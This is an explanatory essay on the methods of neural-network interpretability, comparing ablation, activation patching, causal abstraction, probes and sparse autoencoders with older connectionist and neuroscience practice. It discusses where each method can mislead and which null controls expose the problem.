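Neuroscientists often locate a brain region by what it responds to. To find areas involved in language, they compare people's brain activity when reading sentences and when reading lists of made-up words. Researchers can run the same comparison on a language model, rank its units by the difference in activity and ablate the top 1%.

If ablating the top 1% of units for language lowered a model's grammar score from 90% to 50% but its arithmetic score only from 80% to 75%, and ablating the top 1% for arithmetic did the reverse, the result would be a double dissociation. PDP modellers had already produced double dissociations in networks without separate modules. The ranking is also a problem, because it always has a top 1%, even if selectivity for language varies smoothly across units with no natural boundary. Researchers could look for a boundary by ablating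 the next 1%, then the next, to see whether the damage to grammar drops sharply at some point. They should also ablate random units that are equally active, since removing strong signals might harm almost any ability.

How selectively a unit responds is also a poor guide to how much the network depends on it. Hu and colleagues cite a 2018 study of artificial networks by Ari Morcos and others that found this. However, a 2020 study by David Bau and others found units with a clear meaning that did affect behaviour when manipulated. Units that aren't selective can also carry information. In the brain's prefrontal cortex, researchers could still decode details of a task after excluding the selective neurons.

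*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* argues that a complex system need not have one correct division into parts, and that the best division depends on whether researchers want to control a model's outputs, understand how it generalises or detect deception. On this view, a set of "language units" could still help researchers predict which abilities an ablation will harm, even if the set is not a module.

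### Networks that compensate for damage

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, and the final total determines the logits. Researchers can therefore calculate a part's direct effect, which is how much its output raises the logit of the predicted word. They can also measure its total effect by ablating the part and recomputing all the later layers. The total effect should usually be larger, because later layers may also depend on the part's output.

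McGrath and colleagues found the opposite for most layers and prompts. They tested a language model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport somebody played. They ablated each layer in turn, replacing its activity with activity from 15 other prompts. When they ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than before. They called this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads. Some later MLP layers that normally lowered the predicted word's logit also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, the two responses together made up for about 70% of the lost contribution.

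Wang and colleagues had found backup heads in GPT-2 and suggested that they came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. Dropout can't be the general explanation, because the model McGrath and colleagues studied was trained without it.

The MLP layers' reduced push is not really a repair. Suppose an early part of the network raises a logit by 1, and a later part responds by lowering it by 0.7, for a net effect of 0.3. If researchers ablate the early part, the later part has nothing to respond to, so the logit falls by only 0.3. No other part has taken over the early part's work, even though 70% of the loss appears to have been made up.

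Layers in many models partly cancel one another even without ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the directions in which layers changed the residual stream, using a scale from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to oppose the one before it, with an average score of about −0.2. Unrelated directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions would almost never score below −0.1. When the researchers varied how strongly a layer contributed, the next layer adjusted its correction to match. Ablating a layer in these models therefore removes some content that the next layer would have cancelled anyway. GPT-2 does not show this pattern, so its backup heads probably need a different explanation.

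Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at single attention heads and ordinary text, where earlier studies had used whole layers or narrow tasks. They defined self-repair as follows:

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the right word's logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up for the other 0.3. This is called self-repair. Rushing and Nanda found it in many heads in the later layers of several families of models, but the amount varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so the model did better without the head.

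Some of this repair happens because the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its overall size before computing the logits. Ablating a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything else in the stream has a larger effect on the logits. Rushing and Nanda estimated that this made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they consider the figure rough. They also examined one head closely on the words where its direct effect was greatest. The divisor shrank in 91% of cases under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Zero-ablating another head sometimes raised the correct word's logit, even though the head's own contribution had also been raising it. They therefore recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the divisor fixed.

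Rushing and Nanda think self-repair is a limited problem for finding circuits, because researchers only need to know whether a part matters, and a few parts matter far more than the rest. A circuit search could still miss a part whose loss the network fully repairs, or misjudge a borderline one. Researchers can check for this by holding all the later parts at their original activity and measuring the part's direct effect. This is one of the clearest advantages of experimenting on networks, since a neurologist cannot fix the activity of the rest of a patient's brain to find out how much of a recovery is due to compensation.

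### Where a fact is stored and where it can be changed

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching that researchers have used to find where a model stores a fact. In one example, a model assigns a probability of 0.923 to "Seattle" as the completion of "The Space Needle is in the city of". Adding random noise to the model's representation of "The Space Needle" reduces this probability to 0.001. Researchers then repeat the noisy run while restoring the original activity at one place. If the probability of "Seattle" rises, the activity at that place carries information about the fact.

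Kevin Meng and colleagues had used this method to decide where to edit a model's weights. Their editing method, ROME, changes one MLP layer so that the model gives a new answer, such as a false location. They chose an early-to-middle layer because tracing showed the largest effects there on average. If tracing shows where facts are stored, editing a particular fact should work best at the layers where tracing has the largest effect for that fact.

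Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, gets right. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice, edits were slightly less successful for facts with larger tracing effects (correlation −0.13). Across edits at different layers, the choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

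These figures partly reflect how well ROME works at almost every layer. At every layer tested except the last, it achieved on average more than 96% of the largest possible increase in the new answer's probability, so there was little variation left for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all of these combinations, the choice of layer accounted for 58.5% of the variance on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, but it still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the researchers made the editing task resemble it, by training the model to give the right answer despite the noise.

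Hase and colleagues suggest that information builds up over many layers, so an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. They conclude that tracing may correctly show where information is carried without showing where to intervene. Many studies had checked their claims about location by changing the suggested part and seeing whether behaviour changed as expected, but that check is weak if changing other parts would have worked equally well. Similarly, damage almost anywhere in Hinton and Shallice's network produced both visual and semantic errors, so researchers could not infer from a patient's errors where the damage was.

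### Patching along a dormant pathway

Networks often seem to represent a property with a combination of many units, which researchers describe as a direction in the space of possible activity. Researchers can patch only the activity along that direction. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses training to find a direction along which patching changes the output in the desired way.

Makelov and colleagues showed how this can mislead, using a network with three hidden units. For an input x, the units h1, h2 and h3 have the values x, 0 and x, and the output is:

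output = 0 × h1 + 2 × h2 + 1 × h3

The output therefore always equals x, and it comes entirely from h3. The unit h1 varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The unit h2 could affect the output, but it is dormant because it is always 0.

Now suppose a researcher patches activity from a run on 5 into a run on 1, along the direction that combines h1 and h2 equally. The patch sets h1 + h2 to its value in the run on 5, which is 5 + 0 = 5, and leaves h1 − h2 at its value in the run on 1, which is 1 − 0 = 1. So h1 becomes 3 and h2 becomes 2. Since h3 is still 1, the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Replacing the value in h3 would have given the same output, although neither h1 nor h2 affects the output in a normal run. The patch changes the output because it uses information from h1, which is disconnected from the output, to activate h2, which is normally dormant.

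They then looked for this effect in GPT-2 small, on the task of choosing between "Mary" and "John". They used DAS to find a direction that seemed to represent which name came first, once in an MLP layer that Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little, and once in the residual stream. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A score of 100% means the patch removed the preference completely, and a higher score means it reversed the preference.

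| Activity patched | Reduction in preference |
|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% |
| One direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% |

Replacing the whole MLP layer's activity slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right answer, but replacing activity along one direction in that layer removed nearly half of it. Most of this effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues excluded the part of the direction that cannot affect the layer's output. The residual-stream direction kept nearly all its effect. They concluded that patching along a direction can create a variable that the model does not normally use. They also showed that such a patch is roughly equivalent to a simple edit of the weights, which may be why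 editing a fact can work in a layer that does not store it.

Some of the researchers who had developed DAS objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) that the MLP direction made the model choose the other name only 4.2% of the time, which they regarded as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several parts usually contribute to an answer, so one part may shift the model's preference considerably without reversing it. This defence seems reasonable, because a change of nearly half is large for one direction in one layer.

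Wu and colleagues mainly object that real representations also vary in ways that cannot affect the output, so the test for illusions would reject good explanations too. They applied the test to h3. Part of that direction has no effect on the output, because raising h3 by 2 and lowering h2 by 1 leaves it unchanged. When they removed this part, the patch from 5 into 1 gave an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so even h3 looked like an illusion.

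But the same calculation gives 2.6 for the direction that combines h1 and h2. Scaling the shortened directions back up to their original length makes both patches give 5 again. So neither version of the test can identify the illusory direction in this tiny network. Makelov and colleagues had acknowledged that the distinction is artificial here, since redescribing the hidden units can make the two directions swap roles. In GPT-2, however, the test gave very different results for the two directions.

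Wu and colleagues would call the MLP direction a discovery about how the network represents information, not an illusion. Makelov and colleagues accept that the layer might contain two real signals that normally cancel, but they think this is unlikely. Their results suggest that similar directions exist in every MLP layer between two parts that communicate. The direction gives some control over the output, so it may be useful for changing the model's behaviour. The whole-layer result is good evidence that the model does not normally rely on that layer to pass on the order of the names.

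### Testing an algorithm with interventions

Causal abstraction extends patching from a single part to a complete explanation. It is the formal version of the test that Méloux and colleagues applied to algorithms for XOR. The test checks whether changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching activity in the network.

One common test task gives a network four items. The answer is "yes" if the first two match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. A possible algorithm has a variable L for whether the first pair matches and a variable R for whether the second does, and answers "yes" if L and R are equal. One test of this algorithm would go as follows:

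1. Take a base input, such as A A B C. L is true and R is false, so the answer is "no".
2. Take a source input, such as A B C C. L is false and R is true, so the answer is again "no".
3. In the algorithm, replace the base's L with the source's. L and R are now both false, so the answer becomes "yes".
4. In the network, copy the activity matched to L from the source run into the base run, and see whether the network also answers "yes".

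This prediction is demanding because the network answers "no" to both inputs in normal runs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

The activity that represents L may be spread over many units. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, a reversible function that converts a layer's activity into a new set of numbers. They swap the numbers matched to L and convert the result back into activity. DAS normally restricts the map to rotations, on the assumption that the network represents each variable along certain directions.

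*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that an algorithm and a network can respond identically to corresponding interventions, such as these swaps, without this showing where the network represents each variable. To show that, researchers also have to assign separate groups of the network's variables to the algorithm's variables.

### When every algorithm passes

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the test becomes almost empty if the alignment map can be any reversible function. Any algorithm that solves a task can then be matched perfectly to any network that solves it, given a few further assumptions:

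- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activity in every layer.
- Every layer has some pattern of activity that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough parts, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.

The proof works because a layer's activity is enough to identify the input. A sufficiently complicated map can compute the value of every variable in the algorithm from that activity, and after a swap it can set the activity to a pattern that produces the required output. The map can therefore perform the computation that researchers attribute to the network.

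The theorem does not guarantee that training can find such a map, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether it could. On the task with two pairs, rotations worked much worse in the third layer of a small network than in the earlier layers. This difference seemed to show where the network stored its variables, but it disappeared with a more flexible map. Flexible maps also achieved over 80% accuracy on untrained networks with random weights.

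The researchers found the same problem in language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters that had to choose between two names. The algorithm had one variable, which recorded the order of the names. A flexible map matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size, and less accurately to the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task. The researchers measured accuracy on examples held out from the maps' training, so the maps had not simply memorised the answers.

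Massaro had made a similar point about networks with hidden units, which could fit data from incompatible processes. Here the network is fixed, but the map between it and the explanation is too flexible. Even so, flexible maps did not always succeed. On the task with two pairs, they reached only about 50% for an algorithm that carried the first item forward unchanged. Sutter and colleagues think their maps were not powerful enough.

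One remedy is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. In the language model with 410 million parameters, linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only after full training, and their accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task. This restriction makes the test informative, but only if networks represent variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had yet found a variable with a causal role that a pretrained large language model represented non-linearly, though researchers had found non-linear representations in small networks trained to repeat sequences. Linear maps could miss such variables.

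Researchers who used probes had faced the same choice between simple and flexible tools, and proposed measuring how much a probe could memorise or reporting its accuracy together with its complexity. Sutter and colleagues note that similar methods could apply to alignment maps, but that the debate over probes was never settled. Their results with random weights suggest that a kind of map should at least fail on untrained networks before its success on a trained one counts as evidence of what that network learned.

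Even linear maps can pass the test for the wrong reason. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a model that correctly chooses "is" or "are" for singular and plural subjects. They add a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect the output. A map can combine this neuron with the direction that controls the verb. Patching along the combined direction then makes "the woman next to the counter" lead to "are", and the test supports an algorithm in which gender determines the verb.

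Pretrained models may contain directions that serve the same role as neurons added for this purpose. Sutter, Yao and colleagues trained linear maps, which are slightly more flexible than rotations, and found parasite features in two tasks, grammatical agreement and the addition of two-digit numbers. Restricting maps to linear ones is therefore not enough to show that a model uses the variable in question. In the imagined case, the whole-layer comparison that Makelov and colleagues made would reveal the mistake, because the model would still choose "is" if researchers copied all of a layer's activity from the sentence about a woman into the one about a man.

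## Reading meaning into hidden units and features

Ablation and patching show what depends on a part of a network, but researchers also want to know what the part's activity stands for. PDP modellers tried to work this out by inspecting weights and grouping similar patterns of activity. Interpretability researchers often train a second model to interpret the activity. Both approaches have produced labels that look convincing, so it matters whether they would produce equally convincing labels for activity that stands for nothing.

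### Six units for a family

In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton trained a network on two family trees, one English and one Italian, with 12 people in each. The trees had the same shape, so every English person had an Italian counterpart. For example, the network had to output "Victoria" when given "Colin" and "mother". Each person had a separate input unit, so the input didn't show who was related to whom, or even who was English.

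The 24 input units for people fed into only six hidden units, so the network had to describe each person with six numbers. Hinton examined the weights between the people and these units. One unit mainly separated the English from the Italians, a distinction most of the other units ignored. Another reflected a person's generation, and a third reflected their branch of the family.

Hinton also tested the network in a way that did not depend on reading the weights. He kept four of the 104 facts in the two trees out of training, then checked whether the network could answer them. Over two training runs, it got seven of the eight answers right, so it had learned something about how families are organised.

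The result supports the six units as a group more than it supports the label on any one of them. Reversing the activity of the "nationality" unit while leaving the other five unchanged would test its label more directly. If the label is right, the network should output Victoria's Italian counterpart.

### Clusters in NETtalk and in Elman's network

Reading weights one unit at a time is much harder in a larger network. NETtalk, which Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg described in 1987, had 80 hidden units. It received seven letters of English text at a time and produced the sound of the middle one. Sejnowski and Rosenberg calculated the average activity of the hidden units for each of 79 pairings of a letter with a sound, such as "c" pronounced as in "cat".

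Sejnowski and Rosenberg then used hierarchical clustering, which joins the two most similar patterns, treats the pair as a single item, and repeats until everything belongs to one tree. In NETtalk's tree, the vowels were completely separate from the consonants, and similar consonants tended to be close together. They trained three networks from different random starts. The weights were very different, but the trees were nearly the same, which makes it unlikely that the grouping was an accident of one training run.

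Jeffrey Elman's 1990 network learned to predict the next word in a stream of simple sentences. Its hidden units received the current word together with a copy of their own previous activity, which gave the network a memory. Elman used 29 words and coded each with a single active unit, so no two codes were more alike than any other two. After training, he averaged the hidden activity for each word over all the contexts it appeared in, and clustered the 29 averages.

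The tree divided nouns from verbs and, among the nouns, living things from objects and people from animals. Elman had supplied none of these categories. He also replaced "man" with a new word, "zog", and ran the network without further training. The average pattern for "zog" was related to the other words in much the same way as the pattern for "man" had been, so the network was placing the new word by its context.

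### What a cluster diagram leaves unproved

Clustering always produces a tree, even from random numbers, and a person then names the branches. The names in these two studies are hard to dispute because linguists had drawn the same distinctions long before. But a sensible tree does not show that the network uses those distinctions.

One reason is that clustering counts every hidden unit equally, while the network's output may depend on only some of them. In this made-up example, the output is ten times the activity of the second unit:

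| Word | Unit 1 (output weight 0) | Unit 2 (output weight 10) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.9 | 0.6 | 6 |
| cat | 0.9 | 0.4 | 4 |
| rock | 0.1 | 0.6 | 6 |
| cup | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4 |

The network gives "dog" and "rock" the same output, even though the cluster diagram seems to show that it distinguishes animals from objects. The diagram groups "dog" with "cat" and "rock" with "cup".

A tree can also appear before the network has learned anything. In a network like Elman's, part of the hidden activity is left over from the previous word, so words that tend to follow the same words will have similar average hidden activity even if all the weights are random. In 2004 Peter Tiňo and colleagues showed that such networks, when they start with small random weights, already form clusters useful for predicting what comes next. They recommended comparing every trained network with its untrained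 state. This would be a null control, meaning the same test run on a network that has no learned structure.

The hidden state of an untrained network could account for some of the division between nouns and verbs in Elman's tree, since nouns and verbs follow different words. It is less likely to explain distinctions that depend on the words that come afterwards, such as which nouns name things that can eat. Without a comparison to an untrained network, a reader can't tell how much of the tree is due to training.

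### Looking for two routes among 100 hidden units

In *Generalization with Componential Attractors*, Plaut and McClelland (1993) investigated whether their network, which read both exception words and invented words, had divided internally into the two routes of the dual-route account. This was the early version of the improved reading network, with 108 units for spelling, 100 hidden units and 57 units for sound.

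They first gradually reduced the activity of one group of letters until part of the pronunciation went wrong. The table shows how active each group had to be for the vowel sound to stay correct, where 0 means the letters made no difference and 1 means they had to be fully active.

| Letters weakened | Regular words | Exception words |
|---|---|---|
| Before the vowel | 0.00 | 0.43 |
| The vowel itself | 0.44 | 0.49 |
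| After the vowel | 0.03 | 0.43 |

In a regular word, the vowel sound depended almost entirely on the vowel letters. The network could therefore read invented words by combining parts it had learned separately. In an exception word, the vowel sound depended on the whole spelling. A network with two routes might behave the same way, so Plaut and McClelland examined the hidden units.

They removed each hidden unit in turn and counted how many exception words and how many invented words suffered a substantial rise in error. The two counts had a correlation of 0.43, so units that mattered for one kind of word tended to matter for the other. If some units had served only exceptions and others only invented words, the correlation should have been negative.

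This is much better evidence than a cluster diagram, because it measures what the units do for the output and the result could have gone the other way. It rules out a complete division, but not a partial one. For example, 40 of the 100 units could do nothing, 30 could each matter to ten exceptions and four invented words, and the other 30 could each matter to four exceptions and ten invented words. The correlation would still be 0.37, even though every unit that does anything favours one kind of word, because the 40 units that do nothing score low on both counts. Coltheart objected instead that 100 units were too few to give each exception its own.

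A third analysis measured how much a letter group's contribution to the hidden activity depended on the rest of the word. Plaut and McClelland correlated each group's contribution within the whole word with its contribution when the group was presented alone. For consonants before the vowel, the average correlation was 0.78 in regular words and 0.73 in exceptions. For consonants after the vowel, it was 0.73 and 0.64. These differences were statistically significant, but the two kinds of word overlapped considerably, and the vowels showed no reliable difference. The hidden activity therefore did not sharply separate regular words from exceptions, even though the network pronounced their vowels differently.

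### Probes and random labels

A cluster diagram shows whichever groups are most distinct, whereas a probe tests for a property the researcher has chosen in advance. Davies and Khakzar give the example of a probe for parts of speech, which receives a language model's activity for each word of "The cat meows for dinner" and has to output determiner, noun, verb, preposition and noun. Researchers train the probe on labelled examples and test it on others.

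Researchers drew some ambitious conclusions from probes. They compared how well probes could read different properties from the layers of BERT, a language model released in 2018. They argued that BERT processes surface features first, then grammar and finally meaning, the same order as in older language software. In doing so, they took a probe's accuracy as a measure of how well a layer represents a property.

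John Hewitt and Percy Liang questioned that assumption in 2019 with what they called control tasks. For the part-of-speech task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. "Cat" might always be 7 and "dinner" always 31. The labels have no connection with grammar, so a probe can do well only by memorising which label belongs to which word. They then defined:

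selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

When applied to ELMo, another language model of the period, a linear probe and a probe with a hidden layer both identified the part of speech of about 97% of words. On the random labels, the linear probe got about 71% right and the other about 93%. The second probe was so good at memorising that its 97% was weak evidence of how ELMo represents grammar. Most words are usually the same part of speech wherever they appear, so a probe can get most of the answers right by memorising each word's usual part of speech.

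The control also affected comparisons between layers. Probes were slightly more accurate at identifying parts of speech on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but they were much more selective on the second, so the two measures favored different layers. Low selectivity shows that a probe's accuracy is poor evidence that the information is in the layer, but it does not show that the information is missing.

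Linear probes memorise less than more complex probes but, like linear alignment maps, they can miss properties that a network represents non-linearly, as its early layers may well do. Davies and Khakzar describe an extreme case of a more complex probe. Some systems connect an image recogniser to a language model and train the language model to write captions. The language model could be called a probe of the recogniser, but a fluent caption would not prove that the recogniser represents English sentences.

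### Information that is present but unused

A probe can detect information in a network that the network never uses. Hu and colleagues report that the same is true of the brain. Neuroscientists can decode an object's category from activity in many parts of the human visual system, but activity in only some of those parts predicts how people categorise what they see.

In 2021 Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues tested this by training networks on tasks for which a certain grammatical property was useless. Probes could still read the property from the networks' activity. Much of the information came from the ready-made word representations the networks started with, and training had not removed it.

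In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues removed information from BERT to test whether the model used it. They trained a linear probe for a property, erased the direction in BERT's activity that the probe relied on, and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until no linear probe could do better than guessing, then measured how well BERT could still fill in a missing word. As a control, they erased the same number of random directions.

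BERT chose the right word about 94% of the time when nothing was erased. Erasing information about broad parts of speech lowered this to 62%, while erasing random directions lowered it only to 90%. BERT therefore seems to rely on something closely tied to parts of speech. But erasing information about where phrases begin made practically no difference, although a probe could read that information well above chance. Across the properties tested, a probe's accuracy poorly predicted how much BERT depended on the information.

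Some of the erasures removed hundreds of directions, so the comparison with random ones is essential.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Probes can find only the properties researchers think to look for. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is supposed to discover what a network represents without being given a list of properties. It relies on an idea called superposition, that a layer represents many more features than it has units. Each feature is a direction, and only a few are active at a time. The idea has a precedent in neuroscience, where Bruno Olshausen and David Field showed in 1996 that an algorithm designed to find a sparse code for natural images learns patterns like those that neurons in the visual cortex respond to.

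An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns a layer's activity, x, into a long list of feature activations, z, most of which are zero. The decoder gives each feature a direction and adds the directions together, in proportion to their activations, to produce a reconstruction, x̂. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard training objective, which the SAE tries to make as small as possible on average:

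loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the feature activations multiplied by a constant, λ, which sets how strongly training favours sparse solutions. Some newer designs drop the second term and instead allow only a fixed number of features to be active.

Suppose a layer has two units with activities of 3 and 4. One SAE has a feature for each unit, so its activations are 3 and 4, which add up to 7. Another has a single feature that points in the direction (0.6, 0.8), and an activation of 5 gives 5 × 0.6 = 3 and 5 × 0.8 = 4. Both reconstructions are perfect. If λ is 0.1, the loss is 0.7 for the first SAE and 0.5 for the second, so training favors the second.

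This formula has no term for what the network does with the activity afterwards. Researchers assume that the most concise description will use the same features as the network, but they need other evidence for this.

### Labelling and scoring the features

Because an SAE may have tens of thousands of features, researchers usually ask a language model to label them. They collect passages that activate a feature strongly, show them to the language model and ask for a short explanation. They then score the explanation by how well a language model can use it to predict when the feature is active. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, describe three methods:

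- Simulation: the language model predicts how active the feature is on each word, and researchers correlate its predictions with the real values.
- Detection: it picks out the passages that contain words that activate the feature.
- Fuzzing: it sees passages with some words marked and decides whether these are the words that activate the feature.

These scores measure how well an explanation matches when a feature is active, which is a correlation with the input. If the explanation is "adverbs of frequency" and the feature is active on words like "often" and "sometimes" but not on other words, the explanation deserves a high score. A feature that perfectly tracks a property the network ignores would score just as high.

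### Features in networks that have learned nothing

Heap and colleagues tested these scores with the kind of null control that Tiňo had recommended for clusters. They trained SAEs on language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. Some copies had the weights the models started with before training. In others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of a similar size, sometimes keeping the original representations of words. They also tested a trained model that received new random numbers in place of a word each time the word appeared.

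The last of these served as a lower baseline, and its explanations scored close to chance. The models with random weights did much better. In many settings, especially with the larger models, their features scored about as well as those of trained models. The SAE's reconstruction accuracy was often similar too.

A random network still receives a distinct pattern for each word, and its random weights change that pattern without erasing it. An SAE can therefore find a feature that is active only on "cat", and a language model can explain that feature perfectly. The explanation scores highly because the text contains the word "cat", even though the network has learned nothing about cats. Heap and colleagues also found in small experiments that random networks may make their inputs look sparser, which would help an SAE further.

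Heap and colleagues then measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a greater variety of words, as one would expect if they stood for more abstract ideas. In the random models, most features continued to respond to only one or a few words. The usual scores had not shown this difference. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that a high average score is not evidence that an SAE has found something the network learned, not that SAEs find nothing in trained networks.

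Other results suggest that the problem depends on the setting. In 2023, Anthropic's researchers reported that the scores did separate trained from random single-layer networks, and Heap and colleagues also saw a larger gap in small models. A 2024 study of networks trained on chess games found that SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Useful chess concepts, such as an attack on two pieces at once, do not appear directly in the input as words do, so random weights cannot simply pass them on.

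### Random parts inside the autoencoder

Korznikov and colleagues used a trained language model and randomized parts of the SAE instead. In one version, they froze every feature's direction at a random value and trained only the rest of the SAE. In another, they froze the encoder's random weights, which largely determine which inputs activate a feature. In a third, they let the directions move only slightly from their random starting points. If the usual measures track whether an SAE has found real features, a normal SAE should score much better than all three.

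It did not. The abstract of their paper compares normal SAEs with these baselines on several measures, where higher is better:

| Measure | Normal SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability of the features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Reading known properties from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The third version did best on interpretability and reconstruction, but its directions were only partly random. Training could change them as long as each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. A direction can stay within this limit and still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a quite different direction that training moves it toward. That is a large change in a space of more than 2,000 dimensions, where two random directions usually have a similarity close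 to 0. The version with completely fixed directions is therefore a better control.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. Each example combined about 20 of 3,200 features, which were random directions in a 100-dimensional space. When all the features were equally common, three of four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, and one of these designs found only 3. The fourth design, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features active on each example, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as they are in language, TopK recovered 43% and the other three designs found 7–9%, nearly all of them common features.

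A good reconstruction can therefore come from the wrong features, much as a PDP network could match people's answers by a different method. TopK's success shows that this failure can be avoided, but that is reassuring for real networks only if their features resemble the artificial ones, and researchers are still trying to find out whether they do.

### Different seeds, different features

If an SAE finds the features a network really uses, retraining it should find them again. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same activity from the same model, in the same order, changing only the random seed that set the starting weights.

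SAE features have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other to make the pairs as similar as possible overall. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both. Two SAEs with about 33,000 features, trained on a small Pythia model, shared 42% of their features, and two with 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. When they trained nine SAEs on the small model, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE did not appear in any of the others.

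Many of the unshared features looked sensible. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1. The feature paired with it in the other SAE was active on single characters inside longer words. Someone who had trained only the second SAE would not have known that the first feature was missing.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) offers a useful way to divide up a network's activity, not a complete list of the features the network uses. SAEs trained with different random seeds learned only partly overlapping sets of features. Longer training increased the overlap, and adding more features reduced it. SAEs trained with an L1 sparsity penalty were more stable across seeds than TopK ones, and earlier studies of smaller SAEs had found that over 90% of features were shared.

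The past-tense networks that Corkery and colleagues trained also varied from run to run, whereas here the language model stays the same and only the tool for examining it changes. An interpretability researcher who wants to explain just one network cannot dismiss this variation, because it affects the explanation.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, offer a partial defence. They estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in a new SAE, across several models and designs. The stable features accounted for most of the SAE's ability to reconstruct activity and preserve the model's predictions. Each unstable feature had little effect on its own, and most responded to rare surface details of the text. Counting features, as Paulo and Belrose did, therefore overstates how much the instability affects the network's output.

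Gerasimov and colleagues also found that groups of unstable features covered much the same space from one seed to the next, just as different pairs of axes can describe the same flat surface. If only the space is reproducible, researchers can say that the network represents something there, but they have no grounds for labeling each feature separately.

### The return of the single neuron

Researchers turned to SAEs because single neurons, the hidden units of a network's MLP blocks, seemed impossible to label. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is the most natural unit of computation in a network but not a natural unit for human understanding. For example, a well-known neuron in the image recogniser InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Several groups reopened the question in 2026. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse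 in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons give as sparse a description of a model as SAE features do.

In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and about 2–4% remain unexplained. If this is right, researchers can study neurons directly instead of SAE features, and the variation between SAEs trained with different random seeds is no longer a problem.

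Cammarata helped produce the early evidence for superposition but now thinks it was misread. One influential circuit in InceptionV1 seemed to store information about cars among neurons for dogs, so that later neurons could recover it. According to Cammarata's essay, no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons. The essay also describes a retrained InceptionV1 with an improved design but the same size and training data. In the last layer, almost none of the original's neurons were easy to interpret, compared with 99–100% of the new version's.

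On this account, neurons that seem to mix unrelated things usually began by detecting one thing and then came to detect others related to it. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". This history explains what would otherwise look like an arbitrary mixture, and researchers can check it by examining the network at earlier stages of training.

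The 90% figure is much less secure. Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and says the number depends on how much weak activity is included and what counts as one thing. One neuron, for example, responds most strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. People are good at finding connections, and almost any two topics are related in some way. A null control would help here too. Researchers could mix the passages that activate two randomly chosen neurons, present the mixture as a single neuron, and count how often a judge finds one main job for it.

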